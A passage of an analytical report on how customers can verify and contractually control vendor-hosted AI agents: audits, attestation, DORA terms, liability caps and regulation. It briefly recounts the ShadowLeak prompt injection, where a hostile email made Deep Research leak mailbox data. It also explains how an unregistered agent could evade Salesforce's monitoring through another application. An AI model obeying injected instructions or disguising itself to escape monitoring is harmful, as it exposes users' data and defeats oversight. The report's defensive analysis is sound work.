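Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has a built-in agent that can act on pages for the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas produced no Compliance API logs and that OpenAI's audit reports didn't cover it. OpenAI warned customers not to use it with confidential or regulated data. Enterprise customers had to switch Atlas on, but OpenAI made it available by default on its smaller Business plan. Employees at a small company could therefore use an agent that left no exportable record, without anyone having decided to allow it.

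### What audits prove

Outside auditors can examine parts of a vendor's operation that customers never see. They most often produce a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the vendor's controls for security and related matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor tests this on samples, for example by picking 25 software changes and looking for evidence that someone reviewed each one.

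Audit evidence is old by the time a customer reads it. According to *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (2026), a blog post from April about OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025, so the newest evidence was more than nine months old. The auditors could not have assessed Lockdown Mode, which didn't exist until February 2026.

A SOC 2 report also doesn't test whether the product resists attack. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, within the period that report covered. Auditors could correctly find that OpenAI reviewed its software changes and restricted access to its servers, even though a hostile email could still make Deep Research leak a mailbox. The label failure is similar, because a vendor can have a sound process for testing new software and still not test the Sent Items folder.

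ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, so the evidence can be about a year old. The certificate covers the vendor's management system and isn't proof that a particular agent followed a customer's rule on a particular day.

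Both kinds of audit are more useful for finding out what the customer can't learn from a log, such as how many of the vendor's employees can edit it. The customer has to check which products the audit covers, because a vendor's valid report can exclude the agent the customer uses, as OpenAI's did with Atlas.

### Proof of which program ran

Hardware attestation provides much fresher evidence about a much narrower question. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or change. A customer can check what is running there in four steps:

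1. The customer sends the vendor's server a random number.
2. The processor computes a digest of the program it loaded into the protected area.
3. The processor signs the digest and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program it expects.

The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer, so the evidence is only seconds old. The evidence proves that a genuine chip had loaded a particular program. The customer still needs to know what that program does, so the vendor must publish the code or let someone trustworthy inspect it. Every update changes the digest, which is awkward for an agent platform that changes every week. The proof also fails if anyone can extract the chip's key, including people with physical access to the machine.

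Hardware attestation would not have detected either Copilot failure, because the servers were running the software Microsoft intended and both faults were in that software.

The method is better suited to a small program with one job. Suppose the vendor runs a gateway in the protected area, publishes its code, and has it create a signing key that never leaves that area. A record signed with this key must have come from the gateway. The customer can read the code to confirm that the gateway writes a numbered record of every call it forwards. The feed would then be complete for those calls, and the vendor couldn't remove a record without leaving a gap in the numbering. As with any gateway, the customer would also need proof that every call goes through it.

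The table compares these kinds of evidence and applies each to the missing file names. The last column follows from how each method works.

| Evidence | What it proves | How old it is | Would it have revealed the missing file names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who produced the record, and that nobody altered it | As old as the record | No |
| Vendor's activity log | What the vendor's software recorded | About a minute for Anthropic's feed, usually under 30 minutes for OpenAI's | No, since this was the log that failed |
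| Comparison with an edge proxy | Whether two records agree about calls to the customer's systems | A day, if the customer compares daily | No, since the files were on Microsoft's servers |
| Customer's own test | How the product behaved in the cases tested | The time since the last test | Yes, if a tester asked for a summary without a link |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | That an auditor found the controls working during a past period | Often many months | Probably not |
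| ISO 42001 certificate | That the vendor's management of AI meets the standard | Up to about a year | Probably not |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip had loaded | Seconds | No, since the fault was in the genuine program |

### What vendors disclose

A customer choosing between agents usually has to start with public documents, which contain little evidence about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. The researchers considered 13 of the products to have frontier levels of autonomy. For only four of those 13 had vendors published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

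These counts cover only what vendors published, so they don't measure how much testing took place. Vendors may also show large customers unpublished reports. But a smaller company that relies on public documents often can't tell whether a vendor tested its agent thoroughly or not at all.

Outside investigators have similar difficulties. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) uses interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety to study how people without access to AI companies' systems could detect AI acting outside human control. It concludes that many of the most revealing traces, such as internal API logs and measurements of how a model is running, are proprietary. It rates the chance of detecting unexpected outside connections as low from public sources but high with a regulator's access.

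A customer gets more information than these investigators, but only what the vendor chooses to export. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that companies which run the infrastructure share data with independent monitors. The researchers describe their methods as exploratory and haven't tested them on a real loss of control. For vendor-hosted agents, such sharing could give customers a second source of information about actions inside the platform, which they now lack. If the vendor rents its servers, the cloud company that owns them can record outgoing connections whether or not the vendor logs them. In an attack like ShadowLeak, that record would include the connection to the attacker's server.

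## What contracts can require, and how they are enforced

A vendor has little reason to share its internal logs, or to announce every change to its agent, unless a contract or a law requires it to. Most customers have to negotiate for such terms. Financial firms in the European Union are in a stronger position because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, lists terms that their contracts with technology suppliers must contain.

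DORA doesn't apply to the retailer, so suppose a bank uses the same kind of vendor-hosted agent to handle complaints about card fees. The agent reads cases in the vendor's database, requests refunds through the bank's API and emails cardholders from the vendor's mailer.

### The terms DORA requires

Article 30 of DORA contains two lists of contract terms. The first applies to every contract for technology services, and the second adds terms for services that support a "critical or important" function. Only the second list includes the rights to audit the vendor and to an orderly exit. The bank has to decide before it signs whether the agent supports a critical or important function. A bank could reasonably decide that answering questions about fees isn't critical, but an agent that can also pay money out of live accounts is harder to classify.

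Every contract must describe the service levels, and for critical functions it must set precise targets. Sellers of online software usually promise availability, such as 99.9% of each month. An agent could meet that target and still email case notes to strangers. The bank could ask for targets on control, such as the share of tool calls that wait for the bank's decision, but Article 30 leaves the choice of targets to the parties.

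The contract must also name the countries or regions where the vendor and its subcontractors provide the service and process data, and the vendor must give notice before it changes them. For an agent, the list should cover the servers of the company that supplies the model. Naming a location doesn't guarantee that the data stays there. In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent could have been running in the agreed country when it sent a home address to the attacker's server.

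The vendor often buys the model from another company, as HubSpot does from OpenAI, so the terms on subcontracting matter too. The contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that large banks' contracts involved an average of four subcontractors each. A later European Union regulation makes clear that subcontracting can't reduce the ultimate responsibility of a financial firm's management.

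When an incident occurs, the vendor has to help at no extra cost or at a price set in advance. The bank will need that help quickly because, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a financial firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours. Most of the facts for those reports would be in the vendor's logs. Article 30 sets no deadline for handing over the logs, so the bank should put one in the contract.

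For critical functions, the bank gets unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. But the parties may agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of other clients. A vendor that keeps many customers' records on the same servers can easily argue that it would. The bank may then have to accept a SOC 2 report, which doesn't show how a particular agent behaves.

The right to test the vendor may be more useful. Some financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists imitate real attackers, and their suppliers of critical functions must take part. The testers could send the agent a hostile email, as Radware did, and check whether data leaves the vendor's servers.

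DORA also requires that the bank can end the contract in four situations:

- The vendor significantly breaches the law or the contract.
- The bank's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service, including material changes.
- The vendor has shown weaknesses in its management of technology risk, especially in protecting data.
- The contract prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

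After termination, the bank must be able to recover its data in an accessible format. For critical functions, the vendor must also continue the service for a transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or builds its own system. These terms cover the cardholders' records better than the agent, because the bank would still have to rebuild the agent's instructions, approval rules and connections on the new platform, then test them with a different model.

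### Changes the vendor need not announce

According to a recital, or explanatory paragraph, reproduced with the European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), the terms for critical functions aim to keep financial firms "in full control of all developments" on the supplier's side that may impair their security. For agents, Article 30 falls well short of that aim because it specifies notice of only two kinds of change: a new location, and a development that might materially affect the vendor's ability to meet the agreed service levels.

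Suppose the vendor replaces the agent's model with a newer one that runs in the same country. The agent remains available and answers faster, so neither duty clearly applies. But the new model may ignore an instruction that the old one followed. Uppala found large differences between models that had the same ban in their prompts.

The vendor could also let its mailer send attachments, or let the agent read more records, without missing a service level. The bank might be able to terminate over such a "material change," but it would first have to find out about it.

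Article 30 sets a minimum, so the bank can ask for more. The terms in this table are suggestions prompted by failures at Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesloft. The time periods are only examples.

| Additional term | What it would address | How the bank could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of a new model | A model that follows fewer of the bank's instructions | From the agent's behaviour, or from the log if it names the model |
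| Notice of new tools and permissions | A mailer that can now send attachments | A daily comparison of the agent's tools and permissions |
| A vendor hook that blocks when no answer arrives | An email to a stranger | A harmless but forbidden test action, with the bank's checker switched off |
| Notice of logging faults within 24 hours | File names missing from an audit log | Its own varied tests, or a report by an outsider |
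| Notice of stolen tokens within 24 hours | Thefts like the one at Salesloft | Calls that are missing from the vendor's feed |
| A control that stops the agent within one minute | An agent that keeps sending wrong emails | Regular drills |

The bank can check the third and the last terms whenever it likes. It can't check the two duties to report faults and thefts as freely, because the vendor usually knows about the problem first. A penalty for late notice helps only if the bank eventually discovers the delay.

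A requirement to give notice of a new model also needs an exception for urgent repairs. If OpenAI had owed every customer 30 days' notice before changing Deep Research, it would have had to leave the ShadowLeak security flaw unfixed for another month. The contract could let the vendor fix security problems immediately and explain the change afterwards.

### Guidance from other regulators

Outside the EU, recent official guidance covers suppliers more broadly but gives customers fewer specific rights. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The agencies ask organisations to anticipate how an agent could fail and to maintain visibility of what it does. They also recommend considering simpler solutions for repetitive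 work, including dropping tasks of little value.

Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance* describes guidance with five groups of practices, one of which concerns third-party components. The guidance is advice, so a customer can cite it in negotiations but can't sue a vendor for ignoring it.

Singapore's proposals are narrower in that they concern only financial institutions, but they would close a gap that matters for agents by covering third-party services that are not outsourcing. On 6 March 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines to replace its existing ones on outsourcing. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS proposes third party risk management guidelines* (2026), the new guidelines would apply to every institution that relies on third-party services, whether or not it outsources anything. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes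 New Third-Party Risk Management Guidelines to Cover All Third-Party Services* attributes the change to the growing use of services that go beyond outsourcing.

Under the proposals, a bank that switches on an agent inside software it already rents would have to manage the agent as a third-party service, even if the bank doesn't think of this as outsourcing. The consultation on the proposals closed on 20 April.

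### How hard it is to leave

The right to terminate puts pressure on a vendor only if the customer can manage without the service. Large banks often can't. The ECB found that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced to external companies by the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so banks had neither option readily available for about 78% of their outsourced critical functions.

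The figures come from registers that the banks filled in themselves, before DORA applied. They also cover services as different as cloud computing and cash handling, so they don't measure how hard it is to replace an AI agent.

For the bank in the example, replacing the agent might be hard because the vendor also holds the case records. Switching the agent off would be easier if the bank still had staff who could answer complaints. A threat to switch it off is more believable than a threat to leave the whole platform, but the vendor would lose only the agent's fee.

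Keeping rules outside the vendor's platform could reduce the cost of switching vendors. Waghmare and Sufi, who ran the experiments on lost replies, divide a business process into four parts: the steps, the data each call may carry, the rules on who may approve what, and the suppliers. If the customer owns the first three, it can replace a supplier and leave the rest unchanged. They haven't shown that this lowers the cost, and the suppliers they describe provide individual tools, not the agent's model.

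Waghmare and Sufi's record of a supplier's replacement can also show success when nothing was tested. To count as successful, a replacement has to leave the customer's rules unchanged and produce the expected result in every test case. When they tried all 160 combinations in a small set of possible records, their software accepted four. One of the four contained no test cases, so it met the second condition automatically.

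With a vendor-hosted agent, the steps are usually part of the vendor's platform. But if the bank enforces its refund limits at an edge proxy, it can keep those limits when it changes vendors.

Supplier failures are common enough for contract terms to matter. The European Supervisory Authorities counted 3,383 major technology incidents at EU financial firms in 2025 and attributed 29%, or about 980, to a failure by a third party. These third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology vendors. The figure counts each affected firm's report separately, so one failure at a shared supplier can add dozens of incidents.

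### Salesforce's rules for outside agents

A platform can impose its own terms on other companies' agents that connect to it. In protocols last updated on 30 June 2026, Salesforce (2026) sets conditions for outside agents that use its APIs. The protocols are part of its API terms, which developers have to accept to get access.

An agent may not disguise which application it belongs to or use a chain of other agents to hide where a request came from. It must use its own credentials, collect and keep only the data it needs, and stay within Salesforce's rate limits. Where Salesforce offers an interface made for agents, such as MCP, the agent should use it instead of a general one.

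The identity rule is useful because if Salesforce knows which vendor's agent is making each request, it can cut off that vendor without disconnecting the others. But the protocols don't specify how Salesforce would detect a violation or what the penalty would be. The table is based on what an API normally receives, not on any description of Salesforce's monitoring.

| Rule | What Salesforce could notice | What it could miss |
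|---|---|---|
| Stay within rate limits | Too many requests from one application | A load spread over several applications |
| Don't share credentials | One token in use on unrelated networks | Two agents that share a token on the same servers |
| Don't hide an agent's identity | Requests unlike the application's usual ones | An unknown agent that imitates the usual requests |
| Access only necessary data | Which records the agent requests | Whether the agent needed them |
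| Keep only necessary data | Nothing | Copies on the vendor's servers |

Suppose a registered sales application has permission to read contacts, and an unregistered agent sends requests to Salesforce through it. Each request carries a valid token and comes from the expected address. Salesforce might become suspicious if the application exported thousands of contacts at night, but not if the agent read a few each hour. The application's vendor might not know about the agent either, if one of its customers had connected it.

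Once Salesforce suspects a violation, it can act much faster than a customer that has to prove breach of contract. It doesn't need to show how much damage an application caused, and it can revoke the application's tokens itself, as it did after the thefts at Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue. Revoking tokens also harms customers who did nothing wrong, as it did in Gainsight's case.

The retailer has the same kind of power at its own refund API. If it forbids the vendor from sharing tokens between agents, it can withdraw access as soon as it finds a shared token.

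Salesforce also forbids agents to test its systems for vulnerabilities without express permission. The rule protects the platform from attackers who claim to be testers, but it could also cover some tests a careful customer would want to run. A customer should get written permission before having an agent attempt forbidden actions through Salesforce's APIs. DORA, by contrast, requires suppliers of critical functions to cooperate in a financial firm's penetration tests.

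### Who bears the loss

If the agent causes harm, the contract may give the customer very little to claim. *Agentic AI*, published by the law firm Clifford Chance on 10 February 2026, identifies a contradiction in many technology agreements. The supplier largely controls whether an agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, yet the customer "absorbs the compliance consequences" if the agent's behaviour breaks the law.

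If the retailer permits its agent to pay refunds of any size, it has created part of the risk itself. But the retailer doesn't control whether the vendor's software checks every tool call or records every email. Often both sides will have contributed to the harm, which makes a breach by the vendor harder to prove.

According to Clifford Chance, suppliers typically provide online software "as is" unless the customer negotiates heavily, meaning they don't promise that it is accurate or fit for a purpose. Many AI contracts also state that customers shouldn't rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions. A customer could therefore configure an agent correctly and still bear the whole loss when it approves the wrong payment.

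Suppliers sometimes promise to cover third-party claims, but usually only those about intellectual property. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, another law firm's analysis, likewise finds that these promises rarely extend to data theft, security breaches or reputational damage. It describes broad exclusions for an agent's mistaken actions as very likely.

Contracts commonly exclude damages for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, then cap any remaining damages at the fees the customer has paid. Losses from a mispriced product or a deleted database would usually be excluded. In some countries the law overrides some of these terms, for example where negligence causes death or injury.

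Both firms draw on their experience of contracts and give no counts, so their accounts don't show how common each term is. They also advise clients on such contracts and benefit if customers renegotiate. But the terms they describe are familiar from ordinary software agreements, and DORA similarly leaves a financial firm fully responsible to its supervisors when it relies on a supplier.

There is little data on how much customers recover. In the report by the European Supervisory Authorities, only about 3% of major incidents, or roughly 100, had led to any financial recovery. About two thirds had led to none, and most of the remaining entries were unusable, partly because some firms had entered a date instead of an amount. The low share is weak evidence about liability caps, since nearly 40% of incidents reportedly cost the firm nothing and most didn't originate with a third party.

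Clifford Chance thinks customers can negotiate better terms for expensive or custom-built agents, including higher liability caps, wider indemnities, access to logs and the right to suspend an agent. Buyers of standard products may not be able to negotiate these terms yet. The firm expects suppliers to offer better terms over time, as they did when online software was new. Until then, it advises customers with weak contracts to bar the agent from taking irreversible actions or require a person to approve them.

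### What a capped claim is worth

Suppose the retailer pays $200,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The agent causes $5 million in harm, and the retailer has a 50% chance of proving that the vendor breached the contract. If *H* is the harm, *C* the cap and *p* the chance of proof, the vendor's expected liability is

*L* = *p* × min(*H*, *C*) = 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000

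The retailer can expect to recover 2% of its loss. Without the cap, the vendor's expected liability would be $2.5 million. The next table shows how the result depends on the cap and the quality of the evidence.

| Cap on liability | 50% chance of proof | 90% chance of proof |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees ($200,000) | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Five years' fees ($1 million) | $500,000 | $900,000 |
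| No cap | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |

Better logs would raise the claim's value by $80,000 under the lowest cap and by $2 million with no cap. A customer that negotiates for detailed records and accepts the standard cap will learn what happened but won't be able to recover much more.

The expected liability may be lower than $100,000. If $4.9 million of the harm is lost profit, and the contract excludes lost profit, the retailer can claim only the remaining $100,000, and the expected liability falls to $50,000. Even without that exclusion, if a lawsuit would cost the retailer $150,000 that it couldn't get back, suing for an expected $100,000 would lose money, and the vendor may pay nothing.

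The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the harm. Suppose an incident like this has a 4% chance of happening in any year, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $100,000 in harm a year but reduce the vendor's expected liability by only $2,000, so a vendor that considered only liability wouldn't build it.

The retailer could offer to pay for the safeguard, which would be worth the price. It would then have to check that the vendor had built it and kept it running, so a hook that the retailer can test is easier to buy than a promise of better internal monitoring.

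### Reputation, insurance and regulators

Vendors risk losing business as well as paying damages. If ten customers that each pay $200,000 a year leave after an incident, the vendor loses $2 million in annual revenue, or 20 times its expected liability in the example. One fault can also affect hundreds of customers, as the Salesloft theft did. When Salesforce and other platforms cut Gainsight off, they probably put more pressure on it to improve its security than any single customer's contract could have.

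Reputation puts pressure on a vendor only when customers hear about the failure. Microsoft, for example, didn't plan to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log. The ECB's figures suggest that many existing customers would stay after bad news, so a vendor may worry mainly about failing to win new ones.

Insurance can compensate a customer for more than the contract does. It could also encourage safer agents if insurers charged careless vendors more. But an insurer that covers only the vendor's liability has the same small exposure as the vendor, about $100,000 in the example, so it has little reason to inspect the agent closely. The customer's own insurer has more at stake, but if it pays the claim and then pursues the vendor in the customer's place, it will normally face the same cap. It is more likely to pressure the customer than the vendor, for instance by requiring an edge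 proxy or a limit on refunds.

Regulators can act directly against some vendors. Under DORA, EU authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector on 18 November 2025, as Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* reports. An EU supervisory agency oversees each supplier and can demand documents, investigate and inspect. A small company that sells agents is unlikely to be designated, even if a bank depends on it.

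A designated supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, that is up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total. That maximum is about half a percent of annual turnover, but far more than most customers could claim.

The penalty can be used to enforce demands for information, inspections and follow-up reports, but not the agency's recommendations for improving the service. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain its refusal, and the agency can publish the supplier's name if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. That would hurt the supplier, but a bank would also lose its agent.

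The agency also needs the supplier's consent to inspect premises outside the EU. According to the ECB, 27% of large banks' critical technology contracts with external companies were with suppliers in non-EU countries.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, a very large customer, decided that a vendor's continuing influence over its product was itself a danger. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal status that lets the government keep a supplier out of military systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request that the government rule out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and to the government's refusal to accept any restrictions.

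On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

In August, a federal court in California had reached a different result on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case it had lost, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

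The courts applied different laws, so the California ruling doesn't directly contradict the decision on appeal, but it gives reason to doubt that security was the government's only motive. The argument about influence would also apply to many other vendors, because a company that hosts an agent can change the model, refuse a type of request or withdraw a tool. The customer may not learn of the change until the agent behaves differently.

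The same influence lets vendors repair flaws for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak. A customer that wants to prevent unannounced changes can run an unchanging version of an open model on its own machines, but it then has to find and repair such flaws itself.
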